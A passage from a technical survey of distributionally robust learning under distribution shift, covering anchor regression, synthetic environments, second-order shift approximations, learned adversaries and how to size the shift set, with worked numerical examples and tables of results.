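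Rothenhäusler and colleagues interpret anchor regression without structural equations. When all the variables are jointly normal, it minimises a percentile of the average error given A. In the worked example, A² is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, so anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of that error. This interpretation assumes normality instead of making an assumption about mechanisms, and it covers only the variation in A already in the training data.

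They also define a nonlinear version, but only conjecture that it behaves similarly. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, train against bounded changes in structural equations for a different task, choosing treatments.

The restriction to known directions is a more serious limitation. Suppose that the distribution of A stays the same in the next dataset but the second moment of H rises to 5. In the worked example, the error is then 1.5 for least squares, 3.5 for the slope of 7/6 and 5.0 for the causal slope. Protecting against the wrong shift has increased the error, most of all for the causal slope, which withstands only changes in how X arises.

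If the anchor had acted on H during training, anchor regression would have moved the slope away from the causal one. Take H = A + U, X = H + V and Y = X + H, where U and V are further standard normal variables. The causal slope is 1, but least squares gives 5/3, and anchor regression with γ = 5 raises it to 13/7. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a simulation in which the shift affects the hidden cause, and the causal slope predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

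An analyst therefore needs training data in which the change they fear has already happened on a small scale. If every hospital in the data orders tests the same way, the set contains no change in test ordering at any γ. The parametric sets of the previous section do not have this limitation, because the user specifies the change, so one hospital's records are enough. But anchor regression learns the directions of change from the data, so the user does not have to name the variables that move or supply a causal graph.

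### From anchors to synthetic environments

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb extended the linear theory with DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). Yang and colleagues describe it as minimizing the error in a reference environment plus γ times the average extra error in the other environments. Anchor regression learns from differences that the anchor can explain linearly, and DRIG also learns from environments in which a variable has become more spread out. Its guarantee again requires linear equations, and the noise in the reference environment must be no larger in any direction than in the other environments.

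Yang and colleagues study what can be learned from one dataset without anchor or environment labels. They assume that the outcome is a causal function of the inputs plus noise, Y = g₀(X) + ε, with the noise independent of g₀(X). The average squared error of g₀ is then the same at every value of its prediction. For another function g, this error may be larger where its predictions are high than where they are low.

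They test for this by reweighting. Each synthetic environment is the original dataset with weights that depend only on the prediction g(X). The simplest ones keep the records whose prediction is at most s and discard the rest. If the average squared error is the same in all of these environments, it is the same under every other reweighting by the prediction. The penalty adds up the departures:

$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-\bar R\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2 dP_g(s),$$

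where R is the squared error of a record, R̄ its average and P_g the distribution of the predictions. For example, if R averages 4 overall but 2 among the lower half of predictions, the bracket at the median is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, which contributes 1 after squaring. Training minimises R̄ + λT(g).

Yang and colleagues prove that, for any finite λ, this objective equals a worst-case error over reweightings by the prediction, minus a penalty that rises with the size of the reweighting and falls with λ. When λ is large, some of these reweightings have negative weights, and the objective is then an upper bound for those with nonnegative weights. This restricted form of reweighting keeps P(Y | X) fixed, so it does not cover a change in test ordering.

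Only recovering g₀ itself protects against such a change. As λ grows, the learned function approaches g₀ if every function with a constant error is uncorrelated with the noise ε. Under further conditions, and with λ growing like √n for n records, its squared distance from g₀ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The data cannot confirm the condition on ε. Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a function's error is constant, but several functions may pass it.

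The condition fails when the inputs and outcome are jointly normal and the least-squares predictor differs from g₀. The least-squares error is then independent of the inputs, so the least-squares predictor has zero penalty and remains the solution for every λ. The worked example is such a case, and it also violates the first assumption because the noise H is part of X. Without the anchor, the method would return the slope of 1.5 for any λ and would penalise the causal slope.

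The simulations avoid this by using noise that is not normally distributed. In the first, Y = 2X₁ + ε, where the distribution of ε has two peaks, and a second input X₂ is an effect of Y. The test data change how X₂ arises, for example by reversing the sign of its dependence on Y. With 2,000 training records, the mean squared errors were:

| Method | No shift | Sign reversed | Noise in X₂ tripled, dependence doubled | Sign reversed, dependence doubled |
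|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| Synthetic environments, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The method nearly recovers the causal function, whose error is 4.01 throughout, with the usual trade-off that its error is 40% higher when nothing changes. On a nonlinear problem, a small neural network did not get as close to the causal function. Its largest error under three similar shifts fell from 5.01 to 2.30 at the best λ, while the causal function's error was about 1.

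A further simulation adds an anchor with a weak effect on X₂. The highest error across the three shifts was 13.85 for least squares, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.22 for synthetic environments, which did not use the anchor. This result counts less against anchor regression because the test shifts lie outside the set it guards against. They change a coefficient instead of adding something independent of the noise. Yang and colleagues also tried no γ above 100. The linear theory gives an error of about 6.5 at γ = 100, close to the reported figure, and about 4.3 at γ = 1,000 in an unlimited sample. With 2,000 records and a weak anchor, sampling error might prevent that improvement.

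The experiment on real data predicts the activity of one gene in human cells from nine others. The training data contain control cells and up to ten environments, each with one of these ten genes suppressed. The test data come from 50 environments with other genes suppressed. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data. The synthetic-environment penalty is computed within each training environment, and the last column adds it to DRIG.

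| Training environments besides controls | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Anchor regression and DRIG improve steadily as training includes more kinds of intervention, as expected of methods that learn directions from the data. The synthetic environments achieve most of their gain with control cells alone and then stop improving. With ten environments, DRIG outperforms them.

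Each method reached these figures under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues chose every method's settings by its error on the test environments, which nobody can do before deployment. Following an earlier study, they also tested on the 50 environments where least squares fitted to control cells had done worst, which favours any other method. Without training environments, the best λ in every draw was at or near the top of the range they tried, and they have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

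## How hard it is to find the worst shift and train against it

A parametric set with one or two dimensions can be harder to search than a free reweighting set with thousands, because the free reweighting set contains every mixture of its members. The expected loss under an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of their expected losses, so a search of the free reweighting set that keeps moving towards a higher loss cannot get stuck before it reaches the worst case. The convex dual reduces this search to finding a single threshold.

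A parametric set usually excludes mixtures of its members. In the laboratory-testing example, suppose the log-odds of a test change by the same δ for everyone, with δ between −2 and 2. Doctors test 5% of healthy and 27% of ill patients at δ = −2, and 73% and 95% at δ = 2. In an equal mixture of these two cases, doctors test 39% of healthy and 61% of ill patients, and no δ produces that pair of rates.

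As a result, the loss is not concave in δ. The model's error rate is 39% at δ = −2, falls to just under 25% near δ = 0.3, and rises again to 31% at δ = 2. A search that starts at δ = 1 and climbs will stop at 31% and miss the worst case. With one parameter, an analyst can compute the loss at a hundred values of δ. If 31 conditional probabilities each have their own range, the worst case puts every probability at one end of its range, but there are more than two billion such combinations. Thams and colleagues note that such problems are in general NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them quickly.

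### Estimating the loss under one shift

Before searching, an analyst needs to estimate the loss at a given δ. The simplest way is to weight the n records from the original hospital:

$$\hat E_{\delta}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_\delta(V_j)\,\ell_j.$$

This is importance sampling. If the weights are correct, the estimate is right on average, but it can vary greatly from one sample to the next when a few records have very large weights.

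Thams and colleagues work out a case in which X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the shift moves the mean to δ. The weight of a record is exp(δX − δ²/2). At δ = 3, half of the shifted distribution lies above 3, but only about one training record in 740 does, and each of those has a weight of at least 90. If the loss is X itself, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is

$$\frac{e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2)-\delta^2}{n},$$

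which grows like δ² exp(δ²). For the second-order approximation derived below, the variance is

$$\frac{1+5\delta^2+\tfrac{15}{4}\delta^4}{n},$$

which grows like δ⁴. These formulas give the number of records needed for a standard error of 0.1:

| Shift in the mean, δ | Importance sampling | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,260 | 975 |
| 2 | 92,400 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 30 million | 35,000 |

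This example makes the approximation look more accurate than it usually is. The expected loss here is exactly δ, so the approximation has no bias, but with most losses it has a bias that grows with the shift.

Importance sampling works much better for yes-or-no variables. Adding s to the log-odds of a test cannot raise any patient's weight above e^|s|. When Thams and colleagues simulated a general change in test ordering, importance sampling stayed close to the true loss while the approximation drifted away from it. When they changed the average age instead, the importance-sampling estimates varied wildly. Many small changes can also produce a large weight, because the weights for different mechanisms multiply. Eight mechanisms that each shift by 1 can produce a weight of nearly 3,000.

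A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. In another simulation by Thams and colleagues, capping them at the 99th percentile reduced the variance but moved the typical estimate further from the true value.

### The second-order approximation

The alternative is to measure how the loss starts to change at δ = 0 and extrapolate. Take one mechanism from a conditional exponential family, with a single sufficient statistic T(W) and the simplest shift function, s = δ. The logarithm of the shifted mechanism is

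$$\log P_\delta(W\mid Z)=\log g(W)+(\eta(Z)+\delta)\,T(W)-h(\eta(Z)+\delta).$$

Its derivative with respect to δ is T(W) − h′(η(Z) + δ). In an exponential family, h′ equals the expected value of T(W) given Z, so the derivative is a residual, the difference between T(W) and what its causes predict. Call this residual ε. Differentiating the expected loss multiplies each loss by ε:

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell\,\varepsilon]=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\operatorname{cov}_\delta(\ell,T(W)\mid Z)\big].$$

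A second differentiation brings in another factor of ε. It also subtracts the variance of T(W), because the expected value inside the residual changes with δ:

$$\frac{d^2}{d\delta^2}\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell\,(\varepsilon^2-\operatorname{var}_\delta(T(W)\mid Z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\operatorname{cov}_\delta(\ell,\varepsilon^2\mid Z)\big].$$

At δ = 0, both are averages over the training distribution, and together they give

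$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,T(W)\mid Z)\big]+\tfrac12\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,\varepsilon^2\mid Z)\big].$$

In the laboratory-testing example, a test lowers the model's error rate from 100% to 7% among ill patients and raises it from 0% to 69% among healthy ones. The variance of the test order is 0.197 in both groups. The gradient is therefore ½ × 0.197 × (−0.93 + 0.69) = −0.024, so slightly more testing would help the model. The curvature is 0.074. The approximation can then be compared with the true error rate:

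| δ | True error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 48.0% | 93.7% |
| −2 | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −1 | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| 0 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1 | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 35.2% |

For δ between −2 and 2, the approximation gives the right worst case, a large drop in testing, but overestimates the resulting error. At δ = −4 it is useless, because the model's error rate never exceeds 50% under this kind of shift.

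When several mechanisms change, the gradient becomes a vector and the curvature becomes a matrix. The matrix entry for two different mechanisms is the covariance of the loss with the product of their residuals. This covariance is positive if the loss tends to be high when both variables deviate from their expected values in the same direction.

To estimate these quantities, the analyst fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z, then averages products of the residuals. This method uses no importance weights. For some shifts, it also requires less modeling than importance sampling. For example, if the mean of a normal variable shifts in proportion to its variance, only importance sampling requires an estimate of that variance for every value of Z.

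### Searching the approximation

Let u be the gradient vector and C the curvature matrix. If δ may have any direction but a length of at most r, the search becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\delta^{\top}u+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}C\,\delta.$$

Optimisation researchers call this the trust-region problem. It is usually still not concave, because C can have positive eigenvalues, as in the example above. But strong duality holds in the special case of a quadratic function inside a single sphere, and algorithms can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows only moderately with the number of parameters.

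A vector δ within the sphere is the true maximum exactly when some number ν ≥ 0 satisfies

$$(\nu I-C)\,\delta=u,$$

the matrix νI − C has no negative eigenvalue, and either δ has length r or ν = 0. These conditions separate the true maximum from local ones. In the example with r = 2, the equation gives ν = 0.086 at δ = −2, which is above the curvature of 0.074. At δ = 2 it gives ν = 0.062, which is below the curvature, so that end of the range is only a local maximum. With 31 parameters the search is still for one number. Raising ν above the largest eigenvalue of C shortens δ, and the algorithm looks for the ν at which the length is r. (It needs an extra step if u has no component in the direction of greatest curvature.)

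The same method works for any single quadratic constraint, so the user can allow larger changes in some directions than in others. It does not apply when each parameter has its own range, because those ranges impose many constraints at once.

An exact answer to the approximate problem is useful only if the approximation is good. For a shift in one variable with s = δ, Thams and colleagues bound the error by half the squared length of δ times the largest change in the curvature between the training distribution and the shifted one. In the testing example at δ = −2, the bound is about 20 percentage points and the actual error is 5.6. The bound is hard to use as a check because the curvature under the shifted distribution is unknown.

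It does show which models suit the method. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, only their mean shifts, and the loss is squared error. If the model is wrong by the same amount at every input, the approximation is exact for every δ. If the size of its error at one input is hard to predict from the size at another, the approximation may fail quickly as the shift grows.

### The face-image experiment

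In 2022, Thams and colleagues tested the two methods on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They needed images for which they could change the mechanisms and observe the true result, so they trained CausalGAN, an image generator that takes attributes as input, on the CelebA photographs. They drew nine attributes, such as age group, baldness and glasses, from a causal graph with known probabilities, and the generator produced a face for each combination.

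The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network whose final layer they retrained on 12,000 of these images. They held the distribution of gender fixed and let the other eight attributes shift, using fully flexible shift functions with 31 parameters in total. They limited the length of δ to 2 and repeated the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each.

The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 91.2%. It fell to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found with the approximation, and 88.9% under those found by maximising the importance-sampling estimate with a standard solver. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling.

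Importance sampling also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it was used to find, giving 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. But when Thams and colleagues used it only to evaluate the shifts found with the approximation, its estimate was 86.3%, close to the true 87.4%. They suggest that the search overfits by choosing a δ at which the estimate is unreliable. Each validation set contains only about 88 misclassified images, so a search over 31 parameters can easily find weights that happen to emphasise those images.

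The pattern became stronger when they raised the limit on the length of δ:

| Limit on length | True accuracy, approximation's shift | Approximation's estimate | Importance-sampling estimate of that shift | True accuracy, importance sampling's shift | Importance sampling's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
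| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the approximation and evaluate it with importance sampling. These estimates stayed within 2.3 points of the truth throughout. At limits of 8 and 10, however, importance sampling found worse shifts that the approximation missed.

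The shifts are also specific enough to inspect. Thams and colleagues took the run with the median accuracy and listed the largest of its 31 changes:

| Attribute and group | Change in log-odds | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness, older women | +0.90 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Baldness, young men | −0.80 | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Baldness, older men | −0.68 | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Lipstick, young women | −0.62 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
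| Lipstick, older women | −0.54 | 95.3% | 92.1% |

All five weaken an association between appearance and gender, which suggests that the classifier relies on baldness and lipstick. The shift was more damaging than any of 400 random shifts of the same length, but this doesn't prove that it was the worst shift in the set. The attributes were also all yes-or-no variables, for which importance sampling should work comparatively well.

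### Training against the worst shift

Training adds an outer search over the model's parameters θ. As with free reweighting, the robust objective is convex if the loss is convex in θ, because no weight is negative. But every training step needs the worst δ for the current θ, and if the search for it stops at a merely local maximum, the model trains against the wrong shift.

Replacing the inner search with the approximation makes each step fast but creates another problem. The approximation in effect gives each record the weight

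$$1+\delta\varepsilon+\tfrac12\delta^2\big(\varepsilon^2-\operatorname{var}(T(W)\mid Z)\big),$$

which can be negative. In the testing example, this happens to tested ill patients once δ falls below about −2.4. Training would then favour a model with a higher loss on those patients, and the objective might no longer be convex.

Thams and colleagues mention training against the approximation as a way to extend anchor regression to nonlinear models. The approximation is exact for anchor regression itself. They leave open whether the resulting problem is convex or tractable. Other researchers have made training feasible by changing the set of shifts or the task.

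### Learned adversaries

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) train a neural network as the adversary. The network is a generative model that assigns a probability to every possible example. The shift set contains the distributions the network can represent within a given KL divergence of the training distribution. The network's parameters are weights, so they do not describe changes to named mechanisms.

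Michel and colleagues train the predictor on reweighted real examples rather than on examples generated by the adversary, because a poor adversary would generate nonsense. Each example's weight is the probability that the current adversary assigns to it, divided by the probability that the adversary assigned to it before robust training began. All the weights start at 1, so the first step is the same as ordinary training. They found that this works even when the adversary is a mediocre generator. However, the predictor trains only on examples in the training data, whereas Wen and Yang's generative set can supply new values.

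Updating the adversary is harder, because enforcing a strict limit on the divergence is intractable for a large network. Michel and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty whose strength is set by a temperature τ. The ideal adversary then reweights each training example roughly in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss, and they train the adversary network to approximate it by fitting the weighted examples. At τ = 0.01, one of the settings they used, an example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. This step minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the original problem. They call this "a rather crude approximation" but found it much more stable.

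Nothing guarantees that the two networks will converge, or even that a stable solution exists, so it is unclear when to stop training. Michel and colleagues save adversaries at intervals, discard those that have moved too far from the training distribution, and keep the predictor whose highest loss against the remaining adversaries is lowest. Because this method checks only saved adversaries, it may understate the worst case over the full set of allowed shifts.

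Michel and colleagues tested the method on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, so that a classifier could learn to treat this opening as a sign of a negative review. The classifier had a single recurrent layer, while its adversary was a six-layer transformer, so most of the computation went into the adversary. They report that the method produced more robust models than comparable methods did, both on this task and on detecting toxic comments when the demographic groups were unknown during training.

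*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) removes the generative model. The adversary is instead a parametric function r that gives each example a weight directly:

$$\min_\theta\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(X,Y)\,\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

Such an adversary does not have to model how likely a sentence is, only how much more or less often it should count.

### Robust bandit policies

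Avery and colleagues keep the named mechanisms but train a policy instead of a predictor. In a contextual bandit problem, a policy chooses an action for each person, such as which letter to send to a voter, and the records show the reward only for the action taken. They look for the policy with the highest average reward under the worst mechanisms.

Each variable has a structural equation that adds an intercept, a multiple of each direct cause and a noise term. Fitting the equations separately to parts of the data, such as different cities, indicates how much they might vary. If a coefficient is 0.05 in one city and 0.1 in another, its range runs from 0.05 to 0.1. The average and spread of the noise have ranges too. A commercial optimiser then searches these ranges for the values that give the lowest average reward.

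The search is not linear, because an uncertain coefficient may multiply a variable that depends on other uncertain coefficients. Avery and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and work out its limits from the ranges. They prove that this is exact if the variables cannot be negative, which they ensure by rescaling the data to between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no variables, they approximate the curve σ with straight segments. The approximation is rough in places. At log-odds of −2, for example, it gives a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.12.

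Training becomes simpler when one can find the worst mechanisms before choosing the policy. This relies on assuming that the worst value of each mechanism can occur together with the worst value of every other, and that the data cover every action in every context. An action that changes a variable has its own equation for that variable, so the adversary can make every action as bad as possible at the same time. If a variable cannot be negative, lowering its coefficient in the reward equation cannot raise the reward under any policy. The min-max problem then splits into two ordinary optimization problems, first finding the worst mechanisms and then finding the best policy under them.

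This shortcut does not generally work for predictors. In the laboratory-testing example, the original model does worst when all healthy patients and no ill ones are tested, while the surgery estimator does worst when nobody is tested, so no single testing policy is worst for both.

Avery and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a KL ball and another that sets separate KL radii for the context variables and the reward. One dataset was synthetic, with nine context variables, three actions and mostly linear equations. The other came from a field experiment on the 2006 primary election in Michigan, with five actions ranging from doing nothing to sending voting records to people and their neighbours. They trained on data from five cities and used the context variables, but not the rewards, from five more.

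For evaluating a given policy, their method had the smallest bias on both datasets. For learning one, the results were mixed:

- On the synthetic data, its policies varied less than those from the KL ball, and the version with two radii did not converge. With a little extra noise, neither KL method converged.
- On the voting data, it did no better than the KL methods, and slightly worse at some sample sizes.
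- When they made the reward a sine function of its causes, which no linear equation fits well, its policies became much worse.

The KL methods alternated between finding the worst distribution and improving the policy, for up to 500 rounds. The synthetic comparison favours the structural equations, since the data came from equations of the same form. But the convergence failures still show that a convex shift set does not make training easy when the policy itself is hard to optimise.

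The smaller sets were not consistently faster. Evaluation took a few minutes with the KL ball and up to 23 hours with two radii, while experiments with the structural equations took less than an hour. The second-order approximation of Thams and colleagues also took less than an hour, but it needed 8 GB of memory, while the other methods needed less than 4 GB. It could not evaluate new policies, because that would have required listing every possible treatment for every combination of causes. For the random policy that had collected the data, it was slightly less accurate than the structural equations on the synthetic dataset and about as accurate on the voting dataset.

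### Costs by type of set

| Shift set | Evaluating a finished model | Training against the set |
|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting | Search for one threshold when weights are capped | Convex if the loss is convex; no guarantee for neural networks |
| Wasserstein ball | A bound from the loss's sensitivity to its inputs | Often through a relaxed version of the problem |
| Generative set | Gradient search, which may miss the worst case | 8 to 32 minutes in the electricity experiment, against 2.5 for a KL ball |
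| Inputs only | Estimate the expected loss given X | Feasible with smoothing, but the error bound weakens quickly as inputs are added |
| Known groups | Average the loss in each group | Adjust group weights during training; large networks need strong regularisation |
| One conditional distribution | Fit the expected loss and a threshold function | Subbaswamy and colleagues only evaluate models |
| Parametric mechanism shifts | 0.01 seconds for 31 parameters, but reliable only for small shifts | Open in general; least squares on transformed data in the linear case of anchor regression |
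| Learned adversary | Worst of the saved adversaries, with no guarantee | Two networks trained together, with no guarantee of convergence |
| Ranges for structural equations | One mathematical program, with whole-number variables if some data are yes-or-no | For bandit policies, find the worst mechanisms first and then the policy |

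## How large the set should be

A shift set can be too large, admitting shifts that no hospital would produce, so that its worst case is unrealistic. It can also be too small, leaving out shifts that do happen, so that the guarantee fails. People who call a robust method conservative usually mean that it admits impossible shifts. An analyst can often detect this by checking whether the worst-case distribution is plausible. An analyst can't tell from one hospital's records that a set is too small, so this error may be discovered only after deployment. A set can have both problems, because its size parameter may allow too much change in one direction and too little in another.

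### The testing example under different sets

Two hospitals in the laboratory-testing example help compare sets. The sparing hospital tests 27% of healthy patients and 50% of ill ones, and the model is 64% accurate there. The model is 37% accurate at a reversing hospital, which tests 73% of healthy patients and 27% of ill ones, perhaps because its doctors use the test to clear people for routine surgery and treat the visibly ill at once.

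| Shift set | Worst testing rates (healthy, ill) | Worst-case accuracy | Contains the sparing hospital | Contains the reversing hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting of test orders given illness, q = 0.8 | 0.34, 0.66 | 69% | No | No |
| The same, q = 0.5 | 0.54, 0.46 | 53% | Yes | No |
| The same, q = 0.27 | 1, 0 | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| Same change in log-odds for everyone, up to ±1 | 0.12, 0.50 | 69% | No | No |
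| Separate changes for healthy and ill, up to ±1 each | 0.50, 0.50 | 56% | Yes | No |
| Any common change, plus up to ±1 more for the ill | 0, 0 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Free reweighting, q = 0.5 | Not a change in testing alone | 50% | Yes | No |

Every set except free reweighting keeps the share of ill patients fixed. The rates for the first three rows follow from bounds that Thams and colleagues derive. If doctors test a share p of a group, a subpopulation that makes up a share q of the group can have a testing rate as high as p/q or as low as (p − 1 + q)/q, within the limits of 0 and 1. Tested patients make up 27% of the healthy, and untested patients make up 27% of the ill. Once q falls to 0.27, the subpopulation can include only tested patients among the healthy and only untested patients among the ill, so the set contains every possible testing policy.

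The set with q = 0.8 and the set with a common change both have a worst-case accuracy of 69%, but they protect against different shifts. At q = 0.8, the testing rate can range from 0.09 to 0.34 for healthy patients and from 0.66 to 0.91 for ill ones. This excludes both ends of the set with a common change. At one end, the rates are 0.50 for healthy patients and 0.88 for ill ones, and at the other they are 0.12 and 0.50. The user has to lower q to 0.54 to include both ends, but the set then also contains a hospital that tests half of each group, and the worst-case accuracy falls to 56%.

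The assumption that doctors everywhere respond to illness equally strongly excludes the reversal from the common-change set. Under this assumption, the log-odds of a test are 2 higher for the ill than for the healthy, however large δ is. With separate changes, the order can reverse if each change can exceed 1. In the sets based on q, only the set's size excludes a reversal, which becomes possible when q falls below 0.54.

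If a real hospital reverses, a user who relied on the common-change set will get 37% accuracy after expecting at least 69%. A larger limit on δ would not have given enough warning, because the model's accuracy stays above 50% under every common change. Lowering q to 0.37 adds the reversing hospital to the set as its worst case. But a buyer who sees a worst-case accuracy of 37% may reject a model that would have done well at every hospital where doctors mostly test the ill.

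### Choosing a radius

A divergence radius has no everyday unit, so an analyst can set it by describing a realistic shift and computing its divergence. For the sparing hospital, the KL divergence is about 0.06. The worst-case accuracy in a KL ball of that radius is 59%, five points lower than the model's accuracy at that hospital, because the adversary can put extra weight on any of the model's errors.

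*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) observes that analysts commonly use a fixed radius set by validation or statistical theory. Both methods have problems when the aim is to cover a real shift. Validation on held-back records from the same hospital favours a small radius because those records contain no shift. The theory covers only sampling error, and its Wasserstein radius shrinks like n^(−1/max(2,d)) for n records with d variables, so with ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

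Recent work replaces the single fixed radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets* trains a network to predict both a distribution and a radius from the current context, so that the set can grow in uncertain periods. In its portfolio study, this network achieved much of the performance of one with a fixed radius while using a smaller radius. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) uses a vector of radii. It simulates samples from many candidate distributions, measures how far each sample lies from its source, and scales the vector to cover the candidate that requires the largest set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) corrects the centre of the set before choosing a radius. It also tests the corrected centre with a radius of zero, which separates the benefit of a better centre from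 that of a worst-case search.

### Choosing a fraction or a bound on δ

The fraction q is easier to interpret, since it is the smallest subpopulation that the user wants to protect. For a change in one mechanism, an analyst can also work backwards from a rate. If no plausible hospital tests more than 40% of healthy patients, q need not be lower than 0.27/0.40, or about 0.67. The same q permits very different changes in rare and common events, however, and so does a bound on δ:

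| Probability before the shift | Range with q = 0.37 | Range when log-odds change by up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 2.7% | 0.4% to 2.7% |
| 10% | 0% to 27% | 4% to 23% |
| 50% | 0% to 100% | 27% to 73% |
| 90% | 73% to 100% | 77% to 96% |

Both columns let a rare event become about 2.7 times as common. For an event that happens half the time, a bound on log-odds still limits the change, but q = 0.37 does not. Users worried about rare events therefore have to allow almost any change in common events if they set q, and somewhat less change if they bound δ.

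A bound on the length of δ limits the sum of the squared changes in log-odds, so equal changes in log-odds count equally. But a small change of δ in log-odds moves a probability p by about δp(1 − p), which is 0.25δ when p is one half and 0.01δ when p is 1%. This is why, in the face-image experiment, the largest change in log-odds altered the probability of baldness less than the second-largest did. With the length of δ limited to 2, the adversary could have raised the probability of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 27% by changing only that parameter, but only to 6.6% by changing all 31 parameters equally. The length also does not depend on how many people a parameter affects.

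A quadratic constraint that allows larger changes in some directions than in others can correct some of these problems. In the testing example, suppose that the square of the average change for the two groups plus the square of the difference between their changes may be at most 1.25. This set is just large enough to contain the sparing hospital. Worst-case accuracy over this set is 64%, compared with 56% when each group's log-odds may change by up to 1 independently. It is higher because the set excludes hospitals that test far more healthy patients and far fewer ill ones. However, the limit of 1.25 was chosen to include the sparing hospital, so this improvement depends on knowing which shift to include.

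### Bounding what the records leave out

A size parameter can also limit the influence of unrecorded information. In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider a housing authority that wants to predict who will become homeless without help. The authority knows this outcome only for people who received no help. If caseworkers helped the people at greatest risk, the rest are at lower risk than the population as a whole.

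The usual correction gives each person who received no help a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of receiving none given the recorded characteristics. But caseworkers may also respond to something they learn in conversation and never write down, such as a history of domestic violence. The true probability z then differs from p, and nobody can estimate it from the records. Edmonds and colleagues let an adversary choose z for each person, subject to

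$$\Gamma^{-1}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-z}{z}\le\Gamma.$$

For example, if p = 0.5 and Γ = 2, z can lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the weight can lie between 1.5 and 3. Γ = 1 means unrecorded information had no influence. The logarithm of Γ limits the change in log-odds, the same scale as δ, but here the change can differ from person to person. Domain experts can set Γ by estimating how much an unrecorded fact might have changed the odds of a decision.

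The bound alone allows weights that contradict the records. Suppose half of the applicants are under 40 and half of each age group received no help. With Γ = 2, the adversary could give younger people a weight of 2.5 and older people 1.5. The weights would still average 2, as they should, but younger people would make up 62.5% of the reweighted population instead of 50%. Edmonds and colleagues exclude such weights by requiring the recorded characteristics to match those of the full population, within a small tolerance for finite samples. They also require what they call historical rationality, meaning that caseworkers' decisions were on average no worse than decisions based on the records alone.

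They tested the method on 15 public datasets, simulating decisions that depended on the outcome itself. The table gives the calibration error, which measures how far the predicted risks are from the observed frequencies:

| Γ | No hidden influence: bound on odds only | No hidden influence: all conditions | Strong hidden influence: bound on odds only | Strong hidden influence: all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
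| 1 (ordinary correction) | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 2.7 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
| 7.4 | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| 20 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| 55 | 0.211 | 0.115 | 0.163 | 0.167 |

When there was no hidden influence, setting Γ to 20 more than tripled the error if the set had only the bound on odds, but slightly less than doubled it with the extra conditions. Excluding impossible shifts thus made overestimating Γ much less harmful. Under strong hidden influence, where a large Γ was justified, the two versions did about equally well. The simulated decisions favoured people with bad outcomes, so historical rationality held by design. Edmonds and colleagues advise dropping that condition where decision-makers didn't use what they knew to help those most at risk.

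### Choosing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

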